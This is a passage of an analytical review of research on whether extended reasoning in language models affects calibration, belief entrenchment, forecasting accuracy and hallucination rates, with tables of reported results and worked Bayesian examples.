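This supports the premise only in a narrow sense. After a trace, the token probability mostly measures how predictable the answer is from the preceding text. Any trace that ends with a clear conclusion makes its answer predictable, however carefully the model has considered the alternatives. Michael and colleagues found the same problem and warn that token probabilities are significantly biased once a model has named its answer. A developer who uses them to decide which answers to check could still miss many errors, whether or not they count as a measure of confidence.

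### Confidence before and after solving a problem

Another way to test the premise is to ask a model for its confidence before it starts reasoning. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimate their chance of solving a problem, solve it with a chain of thought, and then estimate the chance that their answer was right. The table shows the calibration errors for both estimates.

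| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.195 and 0.194 | 0.071 and 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 and 0.315 | 0.188 and 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 and 0.286 | 0.341 and 0.472 |

Solving the problem made almost no difference to calibration on trivia, where the model either remembers the fact or doesn't. On mathematics, calibration error fell for both models, but each model's confidence intervals before and after overlap. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration improved a lot and Claude's got clearly worse. Claude's confidence also became less useful for separating its right puzzle answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.70.

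Kale suggests that extended reasoning sometimes creates false certainty, and Claude's results on puzzles are consistent with that, though in a sample of 200 wrong answers from both models, confidence generally fell after solving. These are the newest models in any of the experiments described here, but their responses were limited to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions to complicated puzzles. Because the chains of thought were so short, the results are weak evidence about long traces or the effort settings that users can choose.

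### Two studies that blame longer reasoning

*Don't Think Twice!* is widely cited for the claim that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. In it, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The model had to guess whether the IPCC had labelled each statement as low, medium, high or very high confidence.

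With no reasoning, the model guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a reasoning budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to about 36% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also guessed higher labels as its budget grew. Its average guess was 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning and 21% above it with 384 tokens. A test on substances that may cause cancer gave a similar result.

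If the experts chose "medium" and the model guesses "high", it has overestimated how sure the experts are. This differs from the overconfidence in the fourth premise, because the model may have very little confidence in its own guess. The researchers did not measure that confidence.

The result may still be relevant to the analogy with scenarios, because a model that reasons about a climate claim may come up with explanations of why it would be true, which may make the claim seem better supported than it is. That would resemble the explanation effect, but Lacombe and colleagues did not examine the traces for it.

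Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give the most explicit account of how reasoning might cause overconfidence. Their "lock-in" model makes four assumptions:

1. The model settles on a possible answer at the start of its trace.
2. Later steps depend on that answer, so they tend to support it, and they do so more and more as supporting text builds up.
3. The model's stated confidence rises with the share of the trace that supports its answer.
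4. Later steps do not change the answer, so its chance of being right is fixed from the start.

Under the four assumptions, more reasoning raises confidence but not accuracy. If the initial answer is right 60% of the time, and average confidence rises from 70% after a short trace to 90% after a long one, overconfidence grows from 10 percentage points to 30. Hiremath and Hiremath expect calibration error to fall at first, as a little reasoning corrects surface errors, and then to rise as longer traces build a consistent case for a wrong answer. The four assumptions describe only the later stage because they rule out corrections.

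The last assumption is the weakest, because if it were true, no trace could correct its initial answer, and the trace about 66666 did. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can change their minds. The second assumption fails whenever a model runs a check that could count against its answer. The third is plausible, since R1-Distill-Qwen became more overconfident when its traces contained only supporting text.

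Their experiment used 47 trick questions and four prompts, ranging from "answer directly" to a request for several approaches and a check. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported overconfidence.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
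| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

Confidence was slightly higher with heavy reasoning than with none, but accuracy was 28 points higher, so overconfidence was half as large. The reported calibration error also fell from light to heavy reasoning, although under the lock-in model it should have risen.

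Something is also wrong with those calibration errors. The calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out in that gap but not in the calibration error. A gap of 49.3 points therefore requires a calibration error of at least 0.493 on the same responses, not 0.044.

Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath warn that uncertain responses may have been more likely to be unusable. The experiment therefore provides very little support for the lock-in model. The model is more useful for describing what would happen if a trace contained only support for its first idea.

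### One-sidedness and length

A one-sided trace is weak evidence because a model can often write one for a wrong answer just as easily as for a right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model could produce a plausible supporting argument for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, finding such an argument should raise the probability to

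(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90)

which is only 61%. Now suppose the model tries another method, which agrees with 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. If the two methods agree, the probability should rise to 83%. If they disagree, it should fall to about 10%. A model that treats a supporting argument as though it were a check of this kind will become overconfident, and several more arguments of the same sort will make it worse.

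Whether traces consider alternatives accounts for much of the disagreement over stated confidence. Models were better calibrated when their traces included alternatives and backtracking, and worse when researchers removed these. Adding "Wait" made the traces longer but didn't necessarily introduce a serious alternative. When Guan and colleagues added "Wait, there may be other solutions" after a model's first answer, the model found more solutions and became slightly less overconfident.

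One-sidedness doesn't explain everything. The fall in the quality of token probabilities comes mainly from the measure and would also occur after a balanced trace. It is also unclear why Claude became overconfident about logic puzzles, or why self-assessment got worse in the image model trained to reason, because Kale and Welch and colleagues did not measure how one-sided the traces were. A direct test would compare traces of equal length that differed only in how seriously the model considered other answers. The edited traces come closest, but they also differed in length.

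Considering an alternative can also raise a model's confidence, as it did when R1-Distill-Qwen rejected Pericles. The increase is reasonable if the alternative was plausible and the model had good grounds for rejecting it. But considering a weak alternative may raise confidence without good reason, as explaining a win by the Marlins did for baseball fans.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Training affects confidence as well as accuracy. Michael and colleagues point out that many developers train models on people's ratings of their responses. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training will teach models to sound sure. Rewarding models only for correct answers has no direct effect on how sure they sound.

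Developers can change this by subtracting a penalty based on the Brier score. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward is then

y − (c − y)^2

If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − q × (1 − c)^2 − (1 − q) × c^2

The expected reward is highest when c, the model's stated confidence, equals q, its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and about 0.21 when it states 99%. Being right more often also raises the reward. When c equals q, the expected reward simplifies to q^2, which rises from 0.36 to 0.49 as the chance of a right answer rises from 60% to 70%. The model therefore can't do better by choosing wrong answers and stating low confidence in them.

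Such a reward can also favor a check that leaves the answer unchanged, if the check helps the model state a better probability. A reward for accuracy would be the same with or without that check. But the reward doesn't specify how the model should reach the probability, and the model may learn rules that work only on its training questions. Lacombe and colleagues describe an early attempt, by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2022, to train a language model to state its confidence on arithmetic problems. The results were promising, but Lin and colleagues warned that the model might have overfitted, learning patterns specific to those problems.

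## Forecasts and contested questions

When a model forecasts whether a bridge will open on time, its most important steps are assumptions about what people will do. It can't check them within the trace the way it can check a count of bits by converting the number to decimal. It also has no such check for questions that divide people because of their values. Reasoning traces are most like scenarios on these two kinds of question, so if plausible detail misleads models as it misleads people, the effect should be easiest to find there.

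A single forecast is hard to grade because a 70% probability is compatible with either outcome. Researchers can instead look at how a model's probabilities change while it reasons.

### Changes of mind that nobody can predict

A rational forecaster may change their mind often, but the changes they expect must average out to zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a new law a 60% chance of passing and is about to read a committee's report. They think the report is equally likely to be favourable, which would raise their estimate to 80%, or unfavourable, which would lower it to 40%. The average is 60%, their current estimate. If the average were 70%, their estimate should already be 70%.

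A forecast can still be more likely to rise than fall. Someone who gives the law a 90% chance may expect their forecast to rise to 95% nine times in ten and fall to 45% the other time. These changes average to zero.

Probability theorists call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. If b is the forecaster's belief, the rule is that, for every starting belief p,

E[b after − b before, given b before = p] = 0

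A reasoning trace adds no outside evidence. Even so, if a model can predict that reasoning will make it more confident in its first answer, it has reason to be more confident already or to distrust the reasoning.

Belief entrenchment, the tendency to update further in the direction one already leaned, breaks the rule in a measurable way. Suppose that beliefs starting at 20% end at 17% on average, those starting at 50% stay there, and those starting at 80% end at 83%. The average change rises from −3 to +3 points as the starting belief rises by 60 points, so a straight line through the changes has a slope of 0.1. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this slope to measure entrenchment. A rational reasoner would have a slope of zero, and one who tends to retreat from first impressions would have a negative slope.

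### Entrenchment on three kinds of question

He et al. had six models reason step by step about three kinds of question. Some were forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, where people predict future events. Others were opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum whose users invite arguments against their own views. For the rest, the model read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept it. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read each trace and gave a probability for the outcome after every step.

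| Model | Forecasts | Opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every slope in the table is positive, and all but GPT-4o's for forecasts are statistically significant. Each slope describes a single step, so even a small one can add up over many steps. At 0.03 per step, about the average for forecasts, a belief that starts 20 points above the neutral level would be about 27 points above it after ten steps.

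Entrenchment was weakest on forecasts, the only one of the three groups where events eventually settle the answer. Across all the tests combined, DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the table, was significantly less entrenched than the others. One would expect the opposite if training a model to write long traces made it more entrenched, although a single model is weak evidence.

Telling models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference. Having two copies of a model debate helped with forecasts, where the average slope fell to about zero. On paper decisions, the slopes were mostly steeper in debates than in ordinary traces. However, a step in a debate may be longer than a step in a trace, so the slopes are not strictly comparable.

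Steeper slopes were associated with worse forecasts. When models reasoned step by step, tests with a slope near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while tests with a slope of about 0.04 had scores worse than 0.25. He and colleagues found no such link for forecasts of conference decisions on papers, perhaps because those decisions are erratic.

They conclude that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy. Most of their evidence is a correlation between setups, but they came closer to an experiment when they prompted models to argue only for what the models already believed. This increased entrenchment on forecasts, and reasoning then no longer brought beliefs any closer to the truth, though it brought them slightly closer in the tests as a whole.

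### What else could produce the slope

Random error in the judge's readings pushes the slope down, so it would not explain a positive slope and would make entrenchment look weaker than it is. If the judge reads a starting belief as too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen even if it hasn't changed. If true beliefs vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points and reading errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, a perfectly rational reasoner would have a slope of about −0.06.

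A judge that looked ahead would produce a positive slope even for a rational reasoner. GPT-4o received the whole trace at once and estimated a probability for every step, though it was told to use only the text up to that point. If later steps influenced its earlier readings, beliefs would look too high before a rise and too low before a fall. Suppose beliefs vary by 20 points, each step moves them by about 10 points, and every reading is shifted a fifth of the way towards the next belief. A rational reasoner would then have a slope of 0.04, as large as most of the slopes for forecasts. Other judge models and two human judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but if they also saw whole traces, they could share the error. Showing the judge one step at a time would settle whether looking ahead explains the slopes.

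The judge was also prompted to give its own probabilities as an independent observer, so the slope measures how a trace changes a reader's view. A gullible reader would show entrenchment even if the model that wrote the trace had not changed its view. This is a real possibility when the reader is another model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a study of probability puzzles, suggests that models find other models' wrong arguments particularly persuasive, probably because these arguments closely resemble right ones.

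Even a genuine slope can reflect an improvement. Suppose that 70% of the events a model first puts at 60% happen, as do 30% of those it first puts at 40%. Its first estimates are too close to 50%, and moving them to 70% and 30% makes them accurate. This produces a positive slope, but the slope would also be positive if the final estimates were too extreme. Brier scores can distinguish the two cases. The link with worse scores suggests that some setups made models' estimates too extreme, while the slight overall movement towards the truth suggests that part of the sharpening was justified.

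### Confidence at high effort

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, makes the stronger claim that extended reasoning worsens the calibration of forecasts. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, which settled them in October and November 2025. GPT-5.2, running at its "xhigh" effort setting, had the worst calibration error, 0.395, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best, 0.120. Nel suggests that long reasoning reinforces a model's first hypothesis.

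Nel prompted all five models to reason before answering and did not vary any model's reasoning effort. The comparison is therefore between models from different companies, which differ in much more than trace length.

The calibration errors also seem to come largely from a misunderstanding of the prompt, which asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". A model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10, but could easily write 90 instead. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave "yes" a probability below 50% only once. Nel's calculation treats a "no" marked 90 as a 90% forecast of "yes".

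A simple solution is to count both 90 and 10 as 90% confidence in the chosen answer. Nel's average confidence figures use this method, and subtracting accuracy from them gives the overconfidence in the table.

| Model | "No" answers | Probabilities of "yes" below 50% | Reported calibration error | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
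| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

GPT-5.2 is still overconfident, but it is no longer an outlier. The three models that Nel describes as using extended or enhanced reasoning remain the most overconfident, so the claim could be right. Testing it would require running one model at several effort settings.

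Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) did vary effort within models in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked nine reasoning models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. These are facts rather than forecasts, but the models had no search tools in the main experiment, so they probably had to estimate most of them. For each statistic, a model gave an estimate and a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

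The models' ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. This is severe overconfidence, but more reasoning did not increase it. Across the models, higher effort produced wider ranges, which indicate less confidence. The wider ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often, and the estimates did not become more accurate overall.

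GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an error of 6% at low effort and 24% at high, but the two figures cover different sets of questions. At low effort, it used its whole budget on reasoning for most questions and gave a usable answer to only 11% of the questions overall, while at high effort it answered them all. The apparent decline is a selection effect, since the few questions it answered at low effort were probably easy.

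Hobor and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence afterwards. They compared each model's ranges with the true values on some of the questions, worked out how much wider the ranges should have been, and widened the ranges on the remaining questions by that much. The corrected ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time. A record of a model's past estimates can therefore make its confidence useful even if the model is badly calibrated.

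New evidence seems to improve forecasts more reliably than additional thought does. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast 230 events at several dates before each was settled. Without research tools, the models' average Brier score (on the same 0-to-2 scale as in the forecasting tournament for people) stayed close to 0.77 from the first dates to the last, no better than giving every outcome the same probability. With access to news published up to each date, all 12 models did better, and their average score improved from 0.670 at early dates to 0.606 at late ones. The largest gains came when the most new evidence had appeared.

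In another version of the test, each model kept a notebook of its earlier beliefs from one date to the next. If models anchored strongly on their initial beliefs, the notebook should have made their forecasts worse. Forecasts improved for six models and got worse for the other six.

### Asking for scenarios and stories

Asking a model to write a scenario tests the likeness to human scenarios more directly. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues put 100 questions about events in late 2024 to four models without reasoning training. They used a control prompt, in which they asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts that added an instruction. The table shows six of those 37. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

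| Instruction | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 13.4 points | |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
| Imagine different scenarios | 14.7 points | −0.007 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
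| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis, which did not account for the same questions and models recurring in the data, also found small gains from the two prompts about similar cases. Scenarios made no significant difference in either analysis after the researchers corrected for testing so many prompts.

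Reasoning step by step moved forecasts further from 50% without making them less accurate, which is consistent with justified confidence. The prompt for Bayesian reasoning moved them even further, but that additional confidence was unwarranted. A model using Bayes' rule still has to make up most of the numbers that go into it.

The scenario prompt had models imagine the event both happening and not happening. This encouraged them to consider alternatives, as did the scenario training that helped human forecasters, so the results do not show what happens when a model develops a single story.

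Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, tested single stories. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. Some prompts asked directly for a prediction, while others asked for a story set later, in which characters look back on what happened. The stories made GPT-4's forecasts significantly more accurate. Pham and Cunningham think storytelling helps the model combine what it knows, but a story may also simply elicit a prediction that the model would otherwise avoid giving.

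The advantage did not last with newer models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared the two kinds of prompt on Metaculus questions and found that the models did better when asked directly. The reasoning model o3 made the best direct forecasts but came fifth of 12 when it had to write a story, behind GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are not reasoning models. Reasoning models are good at weighing alternatives, and a story may leave less room for this because it has to follow one course of events.

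### The Linda problem as a test for models

Language models can also commit the conjunction fallacy. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (2025) reports that several models, when given classic tasks from cognitive psychology, often chose the more appealing but less probable description.

The original Linda problem is a poor test, however, because textbooks and websites have discussed it for decades, so models have probably seen the answer. Researchers therefore alter it. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Jiang and colleagues changed names and added celebrities or irrelevant facts to well-known problems of this kind. The models' answers depended on such details, so the models were partly responding to familiar wording.

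Malek and colleagues took 97 famous puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious. One puzzle asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour if any two of different colours both turn into the third colour when they meet. The answer is no, but it becomes yes with 15 purple chameleons, because each can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the originals and poorly on the easy versions, often because they repeated steps from the harder solution. o1, an early reasoning model, made this mistake on an altered version of the Linda problem.

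Gema and colleagues found the same error on trivial questions that resembled the birthday paradox. This error has little to do with being misled by a vivid description. Every model did better when Malek and colleagues put their easy problems into unfamiliar settings.

Reasoning seems to help on other counterintuitive probability problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that models generally did better with reasoning switched on, although misleading suggestions still made even strong models noticeably less accurate.

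### Looking for evidence against an idea

A reasoner can avoid the conjunction fallacy and still collect evidence on only one side, a habit known as confirmation bias. Peter Wason devised the classic test of it in 1960. Players learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and they try to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and propose 8, 10, 12, which fits. But the rule allows any increasing numbers, and to find that out, a player has to propose a set that breaks their own guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

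In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play 80 games of this kind, with varied rules and up to 45 turns each. Three of the models could play with reasoning, or "thinking", on or off.

| Model | Rules discovered without and with thinking | Tests that broke the model's own guess, without and with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% and 21% | 26% and 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% and 34% | 42% and 16% |
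| Qwen3-32B | 33% and 41% | 33% and 12% |

With thinking on, the models discovered more rules, presumably because their guesses were better, even though they tried less often to disprove those guesses. A test that fits the guess can also expose a mistake if the secret rule is narrower than the guess, but Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which such tests reveal little.

The habit was fairly easy to change. When Qwen3-32B with thinking was told to propose sets that were in some way the opposite of the previous one, it proposed sets that didn't fit its own guess in 35% of tests and discovered 61% of the rules. So these models can look for counterevidence but often don't unless asked. In the game, an accurate reply after every test gives them a chance to notice a mistake. A model that forecasts from memory gets no replies, so one-sided searching could do more damage there.

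In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) measured how strongly three small models favoured each option of a multiple-choice question before letting them reason. On common-sense questions, a model with a strong initial preference wrote a shorter trace, gave fewer reasons against the other options and usually kept its answer.

A rational reasoner who is 95% sure of an answer should seldom change it, so a model that keeps its answer is not necessarily biased. It is more worrying that the models gave few reasons against the alternatives, because they also did this when their strong preference was wrong. But the traces that accompanied strong preferences were short, so this is not a case of a model becoming convinced through long reasoning.

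### Results against professional forecasters

By 2026 the best AI systems forecast nearly as well as professionals, which is evidence that these biases did not seriously damage their forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters at Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

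The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses a different set of questions and draws a similar conclusion about superforecasters, who are chosen for their exceptional forecasting records. This comparison is less direct because the human forecasts date from 2024.

Metaculus scores the probabilities themselves, so a badly overconfident team would have lost many points. The bots' results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that reasoning about uncertain events makes AI forecasts unreliable in general. They are weaker evidence about any single trace, because combining ten forecasts cancels some of the errors in each. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an ordinary bot is a much worse guide than the ten best bots combined.

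## False factual claims in and after reasoning

Suppose a model forecasts when a bridge will be finished by recalling that work began in March 2024 and adding five years. If work really began in March 2025, the addition is right but the answer is a year too early. The model can't find the true date by thinking longer, because nothing else in the trace implies it. It needs to have learned the date in training or to look it up.

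Unsupported details could build up in a reasoning trace as they do in a scenario, most easily when the model recalls facts. Researchers call a generated claim a hallucination if it is false or if the evidence the task allows doesn't support it.

### The alarm of 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, whose results on PersonQA, a test of publicly known facts about people, caused some alarm. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives the first two columns of figures below. The other two are calculated from them, assuming both published rates are shares of all the questions.

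| Model | Right | Hallucinated | No answer | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

o3 hallucinated twice as often as the older o1, and o4-mini three times as often. Many commentators concluded that better reasoning was making models less truthful. But o1 is a reasoning model too, so the comparison does not show what reasoning does. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. The company added that the cause needed more research.

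That explanation seems to cover only part of the increase, because o3's answers were also less reliable on average than o1's. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, and it got 12 more right and 17 more wrong.

### More claims and less accurate claims

A longer answer can contain more false claims even if the share of its claims that are false stays the same. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims contains 0.5 false claims on average, and an answer with 20 contains 1. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim rises from 40% to 64%.

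The more factual claims an answer makes, the less likely it is that all of them are true. This matters to users who need the whole answer to be true. A lawyer who files a brief with 20 citations, for example, can get into trouble if one of the cases is invented. A user who wants to know a single date cares more about how often individual claims are false.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities closely enough to compare them. It asked models hard questions about law, medicine, research papers and code, each with two follow-ups. Except on the coding questions, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim, and a second model checked whether the source existed and supported the claim. For the legal questions, the study also varied the reasoning effort. The last column below is the number of claims multiplied by the rate.

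| Model and effort | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | False claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

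From low to high effort, the share of Claude's claims that were false fell slightly, but the number of false claims rose by about a fifth because it made more claims. The true increase was probably larger, since the researchers checked at most five claims per response. GPT-5.2 became much more accurate once it reasoned at all, but it did worse at medium effort than at low.

Fan and colleagues suggest that longer, more detailed responses create more risk of hallucination. The extra length explains a higher number of false claims, but it explains a higher rate only if the added claims are harder to get right, which they may well be. Suppose a model's first five claims about a person are well known and each has a 2% chance of being false, while the next five are obscure and each has a 20% chance. Including all ten raises the expected error rate from 2% to 11%, although the first five are as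 reliable as before.

The scoring can also turn a higher number of errors into a higher hallucination rate. For the coding questions, Fan and colleagues counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained a single invented package or function, so a longer program would score worse even if each line were as reliable as before.

Web search reduced hallucinations more than reasoning did. Averaged over the four subjects, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding web search lowered it to 38.2%. Search mostly stopped the model from citing sources that don't exist. On questions about research papers, about half of its claims still went beyond what their sources supported.

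### Guesses and learned errors

A model may give a false answer because it learned something false, or because it had no good answer and guessed. If it learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably give that date on most runs. A guess is more likely to change from run to run, and the model could have answered "I don't know" instead.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models answer when they should have declined. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Two models can give the same number of right answers and still have very different rates. If both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, a model that answers 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16 has a rate of 60%, while one that answers four wrongly and declines 36 has a rate of 10%.

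A low rate on this test means that a model usually declines when it lacks the right answer, but a high rate could come from guessing, from false information the model has learned, or both. Comparing models on the test also can't show whether a longer trace makes a model guess more, because the models differ in many other ways.

Models seem to guess most about things they half know. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented artworks and research papers. Models declined the questions about invented items more often. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real but obscure painting leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess about it has some chance of being right. The effect of reasoning on guessing seems to vary by model. With thinking on, GPT-5.2 declined more questions, especially about obscure facts, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

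### The same model with more reasoning

Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can help the model recall one it has learned. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA with thinking off and then on. The table shows three of the five model sizes they tested.

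| Parameters | Right without thinking | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong | Right with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

Thinking improved accuracy at every model size, but with thinking, the 8-billion-parameter model failed about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without it. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because two runs in the same mode can also disagree. The traces that led to them often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". In earlier experiments, considering alternatives made models' stated confidence more accurate, but here it may sometimes have led them to abandon a right answer.

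To reduce these losses, Wang and colleagues trained models on groups of attempts that mixed reasoning traces with direct answers. A trace that ended in a wrong answer scored badly if direct answers to the same question were right. The training made the models more accurate on factual questions without making them worse at mathematics.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) compared several reasoning budgets. Models read descriptions of small artificial worlds and answered questions about them, and a program could check the answers. The "gridworlds" were rooms containing objects, doors, fire and rising water. Another set of questions used long records of commands typed into a computer terminal. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

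| Budget | GPT-5.5, gridworlds | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Sonnet 4.6, gridworlds | Claude Sonnet 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 13.6% | 7.2% | 20.8% |
| Low | 5.0% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 19.7% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 17.8% |
| High | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| Highest | not tested | 4.7% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

The thinking budget made almost no difference overall in the gridworlds. In the terminal records, errors fell substantially as the budget increased, although GPT-5.5's did not fall at every step. Thinking also helped a lot with questions about chess positions, cutting GPT-5.5's error rate from 48.3% to 0.3%.

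Claude's error rate did rise on one group of gridworld questions, from 19.7% without thinking to 27.1% at the highest budget. These questions were about causes and effects, such as which parts of a room would still be passable after the water had risen for several steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that additional reasoning gave the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states.

If so, this resembles what happens when people build a scenario. But GPT-5.5's error rate on the same questions stayed around 25%, and Claude's error rate on cause-and-effect questions about the terminal fell from 10.4% to 4.7%. The effect seems to depend on the model and the setting.

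More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5 recognise terminal questions that it could not answer from the record. Its error rate on questions about the limits of the evidence was 19.2% without reasoning, 15.7% at high effort, and between 21% and 23% at the other three effort settings.

All these tests gave the model a description of the world, so they measured how well it kept track of that world rather than how well it recalled facts. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests the limits of models' knowledge by asking about things that don't exist. Jung and Gonen combined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appeared in a very large collection of text. They counted a response as a hallucination if it gave information about such a thing as though it were real.

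The two models they classed as reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated more than most of the others, except when asked directly whether the thing existed. But Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, had the worst results. The table shows GPT-OSS-20B's hallucination rates for invented terms at two effort settings.

| Question | Low effort | Medium effort | Responses finished at medium effort |
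|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Where was it discovered? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

The model rarely generated claims that an invented term existed, but it often gave a place of discovery for the term when asked. People who have to explain an outcome also start by assuming it happened.

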